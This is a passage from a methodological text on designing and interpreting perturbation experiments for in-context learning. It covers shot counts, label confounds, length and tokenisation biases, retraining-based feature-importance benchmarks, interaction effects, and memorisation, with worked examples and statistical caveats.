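Label coverage matters little for the film reviews, where a few demonstrations will usually include both labels. In a task with many labels, it could account for much of the benefit of a longer prompt.

Chance variation is most obvious at k = 1, where about half of the "perturbed" prompts in a two-class task are identical to the originals. The average loss will therefore be small even if the model relies on the label. Flipping the label instead would change every prompt.

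### Designs that separate the causes

Filler text can separate length and distance from the number of demonstrations. Suppose the loss is larger at k = 64 than at k = 8. The experimenter writes filler as long as the 56 missing demonstrations and compares four layouts, each with original and perturbed labels:

1. Eight demonstrations, then the query.
2. Filler, eight demonstrations, then the query.
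3. Eight demonstrations, filler, then the query.
4. Sixty-four demonstrations, then the query.

The added text causes any difference in loss between layouts 1 and 2. Its position, which sets the distance between the demonstrations and the query, causes any difference between layouts 2 and 3. If the loss is equally small in layouts 1 to 3, length and distance probably don't explain the larger loss in layout 4. The filler should be ordinary prose without labels, so that the model doesn't treat it as more demonstrations. It must also be identical in the original and perturbed prompts, since irrelevant text can lower accuracy by itself.

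To separate the number of perturbed demonstrations from their share, the experimenter runs two series that coincide at one shot count:

| Shot count | Flipped labels, fixed number | Flipped labels, fixed share |
|---|---|---|
| k = 16 | 4 | 4 |
| k = 32 | 4 | 8 |
| k = 64 | 4 | 16 |

If the loss depends on the number of flipped demonstrations, it will stay level as the shot count rises in the fixed-number series and grow in the fixed-share series. If it depends on the share, it will shrink in the fixed-number series and stay level in the fixed-share series. The flipped demonstrations should take random positions in both series, because position also has an effect.

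Comparisons across shot counts are more precise with nested sets, in which each larger prompt contains all the demonstrations in the smaller ones. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, used nested sets to test the common advice that performance levels off at four or eight demonstrations. They drew five sets of 20 demonstrations, put each set in 20 random orders, and measured accuracy after adding each demonstration. They did this with eight models of up to 13 billion parameters on eight datasets.

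The average curves supported the advice, with most of the improvement in the first 8 demonstrations. But individual curves moved erratically all the way to k = 20, and the best score could come at any shot count. A single demonstration could raise accuracy well above the zero-shot score or lower it well below, depending on which one it was. A recommended shot count may therefore work well on average but not for a particular prompt.

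Some of this movement is probably noise. Schoch and Ji scored each prompt on at most 256 queries. With 256 queries, if an extra demonstration changed 10% of the answers without helping or hurting overall, the difference between scores at neighbouring shot counts would have a standard error of 2 percentage points. On their smallest dataset, with 71 queries, it would be almost 4. Each new demonstration also went at the end of the prompt, next to the query, so every step changed the most recent label as well as the count. Adding new demonstrations at the front avoids this because the earlier ones stay the same distance from the query, although the prompt still gets longer.

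### Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations

Newer models can take in far more demonstrations. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) found that Google's Gemini 1.5 improved at both classification and generation when given more than the usual few demonstrations, according to *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024). Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues tested open models with about 7 billion parameters on five classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. For a version of Llama 2 adapted to long prompts, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points.

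Part of the benefit of long prompts comes from showing more labels. When Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations of a task with 151 labels, accuracy levelled off fairly early, but the number of answers that were not valid labels kept falling. Removing some labels from the prompt could therefore lower the score even if the model did not use the pairing of inputs with labels.

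On every dataset, shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling 10. But accuracy was also higher with 1,000 demonstrations, which limits how many predictions can change. If two orders each give 90% accuracy, their predictions can differ on at most 20% of queries, but at 50% accuracy they can differ on all of them. The drop may therefore partly reflect higher accuracy rather than a weaker effect of order.

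A systematic order can still matter a great deal. Sorting the demonstrations by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points at k = 1,169 on the dataset with 151 labels. Sorting made little difference in short prompts, because with few demonstrations per label, a sorted prompt looks much like a randomly ordered one.

Bertsch and colleagues also separated the effect of adding demonstrations from the effect of letting them attend to one another. They restricted attention so that each demonstration could attend only to nearby ones and an opening block, while the query could attend to all of them. On a set of banking questions, blocks of 50 demonstrations recovered 95% of the accuracy achieved with full attention, but accuracy fell close to zero with blocks of fewer than 10. Once each demonstration had some context, the main benefit came from adding more demonstrations. The team suggests that the model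 retrieves the demonstrations relevant to the query instead of combining them all into a general rule.

If the model relies mainly on the few demonstrations most similar to each query, perturbing a random tenth of a long prompt may change the answers to only the minority of queries whose closest matches were in that tenth. The average loss would then look small even though the model depends heavily on those few demonstrations. The experimenter could check for this reliance by flipping the labels of the ten demonstrations most similar to each query and, in a separate prompt, the labels of ten dissimilar ones.

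A model may also fail to find the relevant demonstration. Wu and colleagues placed an exact copy of the query, with its correct label, among up to 127 randomly chosen demonstrations. Mistral, Llama and one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models remained almost perfectly accurate, but a Qwen2.5 model became noticeably less accurate in the longest prompts. This check is useful before a many-shot test because, if a model can't use an exact match at k = 128, a small loss from perturbed labels may only mean that it has trouble finding anything in such a long prompt.

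### Reasoning tasks

Chung and colleagues tested each set of demonstrations in five random orders and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. On classification tasks, the standard deviation shrank as they added demonstrations, as in other teams' long-prompt experiments. On reasoning tasks, where the demonstrations were worked solutions, it grew as they added demonstrations, up to 128. They argue that a model learns from worked solutions much as a student learns from a textbook, and that a longer random sequence contains more abrupt jumps between ideas.

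A repetition with newly drawn demonstrations gave a less regular picture:

| Standard deviation across five orders (points) | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | Largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 (k = 128) |
| Qwen3 8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 (k = 128) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 (k = 90) |
| Qwen2.5 14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 (k = 90) |

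Only Qwen2.5 shows a steady rise, and five orders are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the true value were 1 point, 95% of such estimates would fall between 0.35 and 1.67, so even the rise from 0.83 to 1.58 could be due to chance. The evidence that order matters *more* in long reasoning prompts is weak, but these figures don't support assuming that it matters less. The classification results aren't entirely regular either. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of F1 fell from 3.1 points at k = 4 to 0.6 at k = 64 with two classes, but only from about 1.8 to 1.6 with 13 classes.

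An experimenter who adds worked demonstrations to a perturbation test therefore still needs to test as many orderings of them. Scores on the unperturbed prompt also may not rise as the number of demonstrations grows. Chung and colleagues found that for models not trained to reason at length, including Llama 3.3 70B, scores on reasoning tasks were unstable and often fell with more demonstrations.

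They also tested altered reasoning at two shot counts. They kept every geometry question and final answer but replaced all the worked solutions with the one from the first demonstration:

| Model (accuracy, %) | Reasoning | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Intact | 57.62 | 67.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | Replaced | 57.62 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3 14B | Intact | 66.17 | 73.07 |
| Qwen3 14B | Replaced | 67.01 | 70.56 |

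The replacement did no harm at k = 16, but at k = 128 it lowered the smaller model's score by 1.3 points and the larger model's by 2.5. Chung and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the models absorb the procedures in the demonstrations. However, the losses are small. The scores fit a test set of 479 problems, in which case the losses would be 6 and 12 problems. It is also not clear that most of the benefit of a longer prompt depends on the right reasoning. With the replaced solutions, the smaller model still gained 8.1 of the 9.4 points it gained with intact ones, and the larger model gained 3.6 of 6.9.

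The replacement also repeats one solution 128 times, and it preserves the prompt's length only if that solution is about as long as the average. Shuffling the original solutions among the questions would break the match between question and reasoning while keeping the variety and total length.

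## When a perturbation changes more than intended

When Chung and colleagues gave every geometry problem the same worked solution, they broke the match between question and reasoning, but they also made the prompt repetitive. Most perturbations have side effects like this. A side effect that could explain the change in score is called a confound. To test whether it does, the experimenter adds a control condition, another version of the prompt that reproduces the side effect but keeps the feature under test.

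### Inputs unlike anything in training

A model can fail on an altered input because its training contained nothing like it. The clearest measurements of this come from image classification, where researchers test which pixels matter by painting over them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) object that a classifier trained on whole photographs has never learned how to interpret painted ones. Their classifier scored 76.68% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. A new model trained on such images scored 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information. They attribute most of the original classifier's drop to the unfamiliarity of the altered images and only a small part to the missing pixels.

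Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore builds retraining into the test:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image by their supposed importance to the model.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A steep drop means that the removed pixels held information that the rest of the image lacks.

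Three common ways of ranking pixels did no better than a random ranking under this test, although they had seemed to work without retraining.

Retraining also changes the question, as the paper's own artificial dataset shows. Each data point has 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

and its label depends only on whether z is positive. The vector **a** is zero except in its first four places, so only four features carry any trace of z. The noise η runs through all 16. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they count as a false alarm. With retraining, it held until the informative features started to go.

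But the original model used those 12 features. If one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, a model can subtract the second from the first. A linear model fitted to all 16 features does something similar, so it relied on the 12 in the causal sense, and removing them leaves noise that it had been cancelling. The retrained model shows only that another model can work without them. The four informative features contain the noise in different proportions, so a model can combine them to cancel it.

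Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make the same objection in general terms in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the features is clearly what lowered its confidence, and that a model for which the altered input was in-distribution would be a different model.

Hase and colleagues still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem, for another reason. People who hear that a word was important to a prediction expect this to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on an unfamiliar input, the output depends partly on accidents such as the random weights that training started from. They borrow the term "socially misaligned" for explanations that convey a different kind of information from the kind people expect. Suppose someone trains a classifier on the sentiment of single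 words, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. The classifier never saw a lone mask symbol in training, so the data didn't determine its output for one. Every importance score therefore compares the output for a word with an arbitrary output.

This argument carries over to prompts better than Hooker and colleagues' does. If an experimenter replaces the reviews in the running prompt with random letters and accuracy drops, the output depends on the edit, but we still don't know whether it depends on the content of the reviews in an ordinary prompt.

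### The same words removed in different ways

Hase and colleagues measured how much it matters how words are removed. They trained versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, on SST-2 and on an inference dataset, and removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words from each test input. They removed the same words in five ways, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the removal method.

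Hiding the words from the model's attention or replacing them with a mask symbol reduced performance the least. On SST-2, replacing the words' internal representations with zeros lowered BERT's score by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask symbol did. Deleting the words lowered RoBERTa's score by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them did. The fifth method, which filled the gaps with plausible words from another language model and averaged the predictions, regularly scored more than 10 points below the best method.

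Hase and colleagues use accuracy to measure how familiar an altered input is to the model. The fifth method makes this measure doubtful because it produces the most natural text of the five. The words it filled in may have carried a sentiment of their own, and so lowered accuracy by misleading the model rather than by making the input unfamiliar.

Their remedy resembles ROAR but uses one model for both the task and the test. During training, each example also appears a second time with at least half of its words removed and the same label. This lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average, raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points, and nearly erased the differences between the removal methods. It also changed how important words appeared to be. On a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the words picked out by a random search lowered a standard model's confidence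 by 55.8 points, but lowered the confidence of a model trained this way by only 31.6. Part of the 55.8-point drop probably reflects the standard model's unfamiliarity with missing words, though the other model may also have learned to spread its reliance over more words.

### Why retraining is rarely an option

Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) leaves ImageNet out of its ROAR results because eight methods, five levels of removal and three repetitions come to 120 training runs. Training a large language model that many times to test a prompt is impractical, and experimenters don't have the weights or training data for commercial models.

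In-context learning comes from training on a vast body of general text, so there is no set of training prompts to alter in the way that ROAR alters photographs. Further training on altered prompts is possible with a small open model, but it would teach the model how to treat them. After enough prompts with random labels, the model would learn to ignore the labels in its demonstrations, and its small loss would not show how much the original model relied on them.

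Retraining doesn't fully solve the problem either, even where it is practical. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the importance rankings before running ROAR. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 74 of 81 comparisons with one method and 76 of 81 with another, probably because the pixels removed under a blurred ranking form solid patches. On photographs of birds, retrained models scored 71.0% after half of each image was removed as scattered random pixels, but 28.2% after half was removed as one random rectangle. Neither choice of pixels depended on the model. Prompts may well behave similarly, so the loss from deleting a whole sentence isn't comparable to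 the loss from deleting the same number of scattered words.

### What can stand in for retraining

The most practical substitute is to remove the same feature in several different ways. Suppose the target is the content of the reviews. The experimenter starts from real reviews with random labels and replaces the reviews with news sentences, then with recipe steps, then with random letters, keeping the labels the same each time. For replacement r, the measured loss is

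$$L_r = \tau + s_r$$

where τ is the effect of losing the content and sᵣ is the side effect of that replacement. If accuracy falls by 5, 4 and 13 points, and side effects can only do harm, then τ is at most 4 points and the random letters greatly exaggerate it. The condition matters, because a replacement that lets some of the content through has a negative sᵣ. Three equal losses would be reassuring but not conclusive, since all three replacements could be unfamiliar in the same way.

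Another approach is to make both prompts equally strange. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the experimenter can compare a prompt that assigns them consistently with one that assigns them at random. Both contain the same odd words, but only the first contains a rule, so the difference in performance measures how much the model gains from the rule, at least with labels like these.

Where token probabilities are available, the model's log-likelihood for the demonstrations provides a rough check for unfamiliar text. If the altered inputs are far less probable than the originals, their unfamiliarity may well explain a change in the model's output. The labels need to be scored separately, because a wrong label may have a low probability only because the model favors the right one. The check can also miss prompts that are odd but easy to predict, like the one that repeats the query in every demonstration.

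### Length and tokenisation

An unmeasured property can carry information about the label. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested this for length on seven two-class datasets, with five models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt had 16 correctly labelled demonstrations, eight from among the longest inputs of one class and eight from among the shortest inputs of the other. They sorted the queries into six groups by length and measured accuracy separately for each class.

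On the inference and paraphrase datasets discussed in most detail, models were less accurate on queries whose length didn't match that of the demonstrations of their class. The models had apparently used length as a cue, even though every label was correct. This bias generally appeared at around 8 demonstrations and tended to grow with more. It did not consistently increase or decrease with model size.

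On SST-2, the biased demonstrations averaged 60 words in one class and 10 in the other, counting the fixed wording of the prompt. Randomly chosen ones averaged 19 and 18. Much smaller gaps may be enough to cause a bias. Schoch and Ji report one on an inference dataset with a difference of about 3 tokens, and the difference in their table of average lengths is only 1.6 to 2.3 words. The running prompt has a similar gap, with positive reviews averaging 9 words and a negative one of 11, but it has only three demonstrations, and the bias usually appeared with more. Because Schoch and Ji selected real inputs by length, their long and short inputs may also differ in vocabulary or complexity. Padding the same inputs with empty phrases would separate the effect of length from these other differences.

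This complicates several of the label tests. If negative reviews happen to be longer, gold labels correlate with both sentiment and length. Random labels remove both correlations, so the drop in score overstates how much the model relied on sentiment. Abstract labels preserve both, so if "foo" replaces "positive", a model could earn part of its score by answering "foo" to short reviews. Editing reviews can also create a length difference where none existed. For example, turning praise into a negative review by adding "I can't say that" makes the new negative demonstrations longer.

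If the loss rises with query length for one class and falls for the other, that is a sign of a length confound. Matching the classes' average lengths in both the original and the perturbed prompt controls for this. Random sampling usually comes close to matching them when the dataset is balanced. Schoch and Ji even found that randomly chosen demonstrations counteracted a length bias they had trained into a model.

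Prompts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, because a tokenizer may split a rare word, a misspelling or a word in capitals into several pieces. The experimenter can detect this by counting the tokens in each condition. As a control, the experimenter can also change the tokenization without changing the meaning, for instance by writing "SUPERB" for "superb", and check whether the score changes.

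### A shift in label balance

New labels can also introduce the majority-label and recency biases that Zhao and colleagues described. The main sign is that accuracy falls on one class and rises on the other. Suppose a model correctly classifies 85 of 100 positive reviews and 85 of 100 negative reviews with the original prompt, but 70 positive and 94 negative reviews with the perturbed one. Overall accuracy drops only from 85% to 82%, but the model now answers "negative" 124 times instead of 100.

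The experimenter can check whether the model still tells the classes apart by pairing every positive query with every negative one and counting how often the positive query gets the higher probability of "positive". This share doesn't change if the model leans towards one label equally on all queries. If the share stays the same while accuracy falls, the perturbation has mostly moved the model's cut-off between the labels. Shuffling or balancing the labels, as in the controls for the earlier label tests, should then recover most of the lost accuracy.

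### Evidence removed and evidence added

Flipping a label replaces a correct example with a wrong one. The resulting drop in performance combines the lost benefit of the correct example with the harm from the wrong one, and the harm can be much larger.

A result below the zero-shot score is a sign of such harm. By this standard, even the factual sentences that Qiu and colleagues used as a neutral control harmed Llama 2 7B's performance.

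Whether misleading evidence does more harm than neutral text can vary by model. With half of the demonstrations replaced, Llama 2 7B lost 5 points when the replacements were reviews with reversed sentiment and updated labels, and half a point when they were neutral facts. Qwen2.5 3B lost nothing with the edited reviews and 5 points with the neutral facts. On a test set of about 110 reviews, 5 points is five or six answers, so the Qwen result needs repeating on more queries.

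The harm also depends on where the edited demonstrations appear, and this effect varies by model. With 24 of 32 demonstrations edited, Llama 2 7B scored 81.1% when the edited ones came first and 77.6% when they came last, next to the query. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.4% when they came first and 97.1% when they came last. An experimenter who always put the edits in the same place could easily mistake this effect of position for a difference in how much the two models rely on the original demonstrations.

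A simple control is to leave out the corrupted demonstrations. If 8 of a prompt's 16 demonstrations have wrong labels, the experimenter also runs the 8 correct ones alone, so that both prompts contain the same correct evidence. If the shorter prompt scores higher, the wrong labels lowered the score, provided that replacing the missing demonstrations with filler text doesn't produce the same gain.

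### A response to the corruption itself

A capable model may detect obvious damage to a prompt and respond differently because of it. Given examples with flipped labels, it might write that the labels look reversed and then classify the review without following them, or it might reply with a question about whether they are a mistake. Its score would then reflect how it handles suspect examples, which may have little to do with how it uses good ones.

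There is little direct evidence of this. Qiu and colleagues found that less similar edits did milder damage, which may support it, but in their example the original has 4 words and the edited version has 16, so length changed along with similarity.

A better test compares two prompts that have the same number of wrong labels but on different reviews. In one prompt, the wrong labels go on clear cases, such as "negative" for the review praising the superb cast. In the other, they go on borderline cases, such as "positive" for "Well, that was certainly a film." A wrong label on a borderline review is weaker evidence for a wrong rule, so it should do less harm. If it does more, the model is probably giving less weight to the obvious errors.

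Comments in the model's answer or reasoning are another sign, though their absence proves little, because a model may not mention everything that affects its answer. As a control, the experimenter can add a statement that the labels follow a deliberate rule to both the original and perturbed prompts, then repeat the test with a statement that some labels may be mistakes. If the loss differs greatly between the two tests, it depends on whether the model treats the demonstrations as trustworthy.

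### Perturbations and controls for the running prompt

The matrix shows what each perturbation changes in the running prompt, whose gold labels are positive, negative, and positive. The last column gives the comparison that comes closest to isolating the target.

| Perturbation | Pairing | Label words | Inputs | Layout or order | Label counts or last label | Target and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
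| Random labels: negative, negative, positive | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Pairing: use negative, positive, positive, which keeps the counts and the last label |
| Flipped labels: negative, positive, negative | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Reversed rule: add a second negative review so that the counts match, and vary which label comes last |
| Abstract labels: foo, bar, foo | No | Yes | No | No | No | Learning the rule: assign "foo" and "bar" at random |
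| Random words: lamp, river, river | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Label words: use random labels from "positive" and "negative" |
| Ferry timetable sentences with random labels | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Inputs: use the real reviews with the same random labels |
| Negated reviews with updated labels | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Negated style: use negations of equal length that leave praise labelled "positive" |
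| One line per demonstration | No | No | No | Yes | No | Layout: try other one-line layouts, with the query always in the same layout |
| "Two hours of my life" moves to third place | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Order: swap the two positive demonstrations instead |

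## When an unchanged score does not mean the part is unused

Editing the demonstrations can leave accuracy unchanged even though the model uses the part that was edited. An equivalence test can show that any drop in accuracy is below some margin, but not why. The rest of the prompt may have supplied the same information, gains on some queries may have offset losses on others, or the model may already have known the answers.

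### Two parts that do the same job

Suppose the running prompt begins with the instruction "Label each review positive or negative." The instruction and the demonstrations then both specify the task. An experimenter runs all four combinations on the same queries and gets these invented accuracies:

| Accuracy (%) | With demonstrations | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| With instruction | 90 | 88 |
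| Without instruction | 88 | 50 |

Taking the demonstrations out of the full prompt costs 2 points, and so does taking out the instruction. Someone who ran only those two tests would think that neither matters much, but taking out both costs 40 points. The interaction measures how far the two effects are from adding up:

$$I = A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{instruction}} - A_{\text{demonstrations}} + A_{\text{neither}} = 90 - 88 - 88 + 50 = -36$$

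An interaction of zero means each part is worth the same number of points with or without the other. A negative interaction means the parts are redundant, so one can largely replace the other. If the interaction is positive, each part is worth more when the other is present. The experimenter calculates the same sum for every query, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and uses the variation between queries to get an interval. A query that the model gets wrong only when both parts are missing counts as 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

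Accuracy can't rise above 100%, and this ceiling alone can produce a negative interaction. Suppose a model is undecided about a query when it has neither part, and each part multiplies the odds of the correct label by 9. Either part alone gives a probability of 0.90, and the two together give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988. The interaction is about −0.31 in probability but zero in log-odds, because each part adds ln 9 whether or not the other is there. If the two parts carried the same information, the odds would stay at 9 to 1 with both, and the interaction in log-odds would be −ln 9, or about −2.2. The interaction is therefore worth calculating on both scales when token probabilities are available.

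*Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a real case of redundancy. GPT-4 completed texts from public datasets, with or without an instruction that named the dataset. The instruction helped when the prompt had no demonstrations but made almost no difference when it had 25 or more, presumably because the demonstrations already showed which dataset the text came from. The instruction about flipped labels in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* also helped only in short prompts. Testing either instruction only in a long prompt would have missed its effect.

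### Removing many parts at random

A two-by-two table becomes impractical when the parts are 16 separate demonstrations, since they have 65,536 combinations. ContextCite, the method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues for tracing a response to passages in a prompt, uses a sample of the combinations instead. Each passage stays in or drops out at random, and for each resulting prompt the method records the log-odds of the model's original response. It then fits an additive model to the results:

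$$\text{log-odds} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here vᵢ is 1 if passage i is present and 0 if it is not. The fitting procedure pushes weights towards zero, so only a few passages end up with a nonzero weight. A large positive wᵢ means the response tended to be less likely when passage i was missing.

Random removal can reveal redundancy that removing one part at a time would miss, because the part's substitute is also missing about half the time. But the weights don't show whether two parts replace each other or depend on each other. Take two invented cases with passages A and B, each present half the time, and ignore the preference for zero weights:

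| Log-odds of the response | Neither | Only A | Only B | Both | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both passages are needed | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The weights are identical in both cases, although removing A from the full prompt changes nothing when either passage is enough and ruins the response when both are needed. Adding a term for the product of v_A and v_B would distinguish the cases, with a coefficient of −4 in the first and +4 in the second. With 16 demonstrations, there would be 120 such terms for pairs alone.

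The additive model does worse as the number of interchangeable parts grows. If any one of m parts is enough, a given part matters only when all the others happen to be missing, and its weight shrinks to

$$w = \frac{4}{2^{m-1}}$$

For two parts this gives 2, as in the table, but for 16 it gives about 0.0001. The fit would then set every weight to zero and make all the demonstrations look unused. An experimenter can avoid this by also sampling prompts that keep two or fewer demonstrations.

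Real demonstrations can depend on one another too. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters assign labels such as "foo" and "bar" to short sentences. The models produced the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. They could still produce a label correctly when it appeared only once, as long as the other labels in the prompt repeated. So a demonstration's contribution depends on whether the others contain repeated labels, which a sum of separate weights can't express.

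Removing demonstrations also changes the shot count, the balance of labels and the distance to the query. Flipping the labels of a random subset avoids most of these side effects. The same additive model still applies, with vᵢ now indicating whether demonstration i kept its gold label. Unlike a single perturbation, either version of the method shows which demonstrations a particular answer depended on.

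### Gains and losses that cancel

In another invented test, random labels leave accuracy on 500 reviews exactly where it was:

| Queries | Turned wrong | Turned right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 plain reviews | 10 | 45 | +8.75 points |
| 100 sarcastic reviews | 40 | 5 | −35 points |
| All 500 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The overall accuracy would be the same if not one answer had changed. Yet the perturbation reversed the verdict on a fifth of the queries and did serious damage to the sarcastic ones. The two counts that Zhuang and colleagues advise reporting, w answers turned wrong and r turned right out of n, give both the net loss and the turnover:

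$$\text{net loss} = \frac{w - r}{n} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{turnover} = \frac{w + r}{n} = 20\%$$

In a task with more than two classes, an answer can also change from one wrong label to another. Turnover does not include those changes, so the experimenter should also count all changed answers.

Turnover needs its own baseline, because almost any edit changes the answers to some borderline queries. A sensible comparison is an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the separator between the fields. If that changes 18% of the verdicts, a turnover of 20% under random labels is weak evidence that the model relies on the labels. The analyst also has to define groups such as "sarcastic" before seeing the results, since splitting 500 queries in enough ways will eventually produce a group with a large loss by chance.

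An average can hide a model's sensitivity to the order of demonstrations. Gao and Gao shuffled twelve demonstrations and measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. The average margin stayed the same, but on half of the prompts the margin changed by more than 1 nat (the unit of natural logarithms), enough to change the odds between the two labels by a factor of at least 2.7. If the original order was itself random, shuffling replaces one random order with another, so the two averages must agree apart from chance, however sensitive the model is. To find out whether order has a systematic effect, an experimenter has to compare specific arrangements, such as prompts that end with a demonstration of the same class as the query and prompts that don't.

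### What the model brings to the prompt

Random labels may leave the score on film reviews unchanged because the model can recognise praise without help from the labels. Pan and colleagues call this task recognition, and it doesn't show that the model couldn't learn a task from them.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, treat the training data as a mixture of many hidden tasks. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a model can learn these tasks efficiently from demonstrations. Their analysis suggests that in-context learning is more about identifying the task than learning it. If that holds for real models, labels are redundant if something else in the prompt, such as the field name "Sentiment:", identifies the task.

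Gao and Gao use natural and flipped labels together to separate what the demonstrations contribute from what the label words already mean. They measure the margin in favour of the label that the demonstrations call for. With natural labels, the demonstrations and the words' meaning favour the same answer, and with flipped labels they favour opposite ones. If R is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and P the part that follows the meaning, then

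$$M_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad M_{\text{flipped}} = R - P, \qquad R = \frac{M_{\text{natural}} + M_{\text{flipped}}}{2}$$

The results for four sizes of the Qwen3 model were:

| Margin (nats) | Natural labels | Flipped labels | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
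| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

With flipped labels, the smallest model has no preference on average because the pull of the demonstrations is about as strong as that of the words' meaning, and in the opposite direction. This result could be mistaken for a failure to learn anything from the demonstrations. The same figures suggest why random labels can seem harmless. If random labels removed R and left P unchanged, the smallest model's margin would fall by half, from 2.18 to 1.10, but the model would still favour the correct label on average, and many of its answers would not change.

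This calculation needs only token probabilities and two versions of each prompt, so it is easy to add to an ordinary label test. But P is not quite the preference the model would have without demonstrations. Even flipped demonstrations show that the task is about sentiment, which may make the model rely more on the usual meanings of the words.

### A task that no model could have seen

To rule out prior knowledge, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* includes a task built from private messages. Two of its authors took the last 151 messages they had sent each other on Slack and removed 42 unsuitable ones, such as web links and meeting notes. This left 58 messages by one and 51 by the other, with a median length of 68 characters. The model had to identify which of the two wrote a given message. Since the messages had never been public, the model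 could link each person to a writing style only through the labelled demonstrations.

On average over 500 random draws of messages, every model except the instruction-tuned Falcon 7B did better than guessing. Accuracy rose with more demonstrations, and larger Llama 2 models did better than smaller ones. So the models must have used the labels, even those whose accuracy barely falls when the labels on film reviews are random. The paper concludes that language models can learn truly new tasks from a prompt.

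The models may have learned something narrower than the two people's styles. The set includes runs of consecutive messages by the same person, and the prompts mix all the messages in random order, so a query about a trip could appear in the same prompt as another message about that trip, labelled with its author's name. A model could then answer correctly by matching topics, without recognising either person's style. Testing on messages from a later month would remove most of these matches. The result would depend on the labels whether the models matched topics or styles, so they did learn, but it is unclear how far that learning generalises.

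### Demonstrations that bring out memorised text

A model's prior knowledge can include the exact wording of a test item. Golchin and colleagues took 200 texts from the training portion of each of four public datasets and gave GPT-4 the first part of each text to complete. As demonstrations, they used other texts from the same dataset, split in the same way. They counted a completion as memorised if a GPT-4 classifier labelled it an exact or near-exact match to the original, and people then checked the classifications.

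Without demonstrations or an instruction, GPT-4 reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the texts, depending on the dataset. With 25 or 50 demonstrations it reproduced 18% to 63.5%, and with 100 or 200, 24% to 75%. Removing the labels from the demonstrations made little difference on three of the datasets. Golchin and colleagues see this as consistent with Min and colleagues' finding that random labels do little harm, since a model may not need the labels if the inputs alone help it recall its training data.

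Some of these completions could be guesses. WNLI, a dataset about what pronouns refer to, contains the sentence "Pete envies Martin although he is very successful." The second part is "Pete is very successful." A few demonstrations are enough to show that the second part replaces the pronoun with a name. That leaves two candidates, and the label helps to choose between them. When the team removed the labels, the match rate on WNLI fell by 22.5 points with 200 demonstrations, because GPT-4 often wrote the other candidate. We would expect the same from a model that had learned the pattern but never memorised the sentence. WNLI had the highest match rate of the four datasets, so part of the rise there probably comes from learning the format.

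The link between memorisation and performance is uncertain too. The correlation between the share of memorised texts and accuracy on the original task was 1.00 for WNLI, 0.91 for TREC (questions sorted by type) and 0.88 for DBpedia, but −0.30 for RTE. Each correlation was calculated across only five shot counts, and any two quantities that rise as demonstrations are added will be strongly correlated. GPT-4 was also more accurate on memorised texts than on the rest at nearly every shot count. This is better evidence of a link, but the memorised texts may have been easier.

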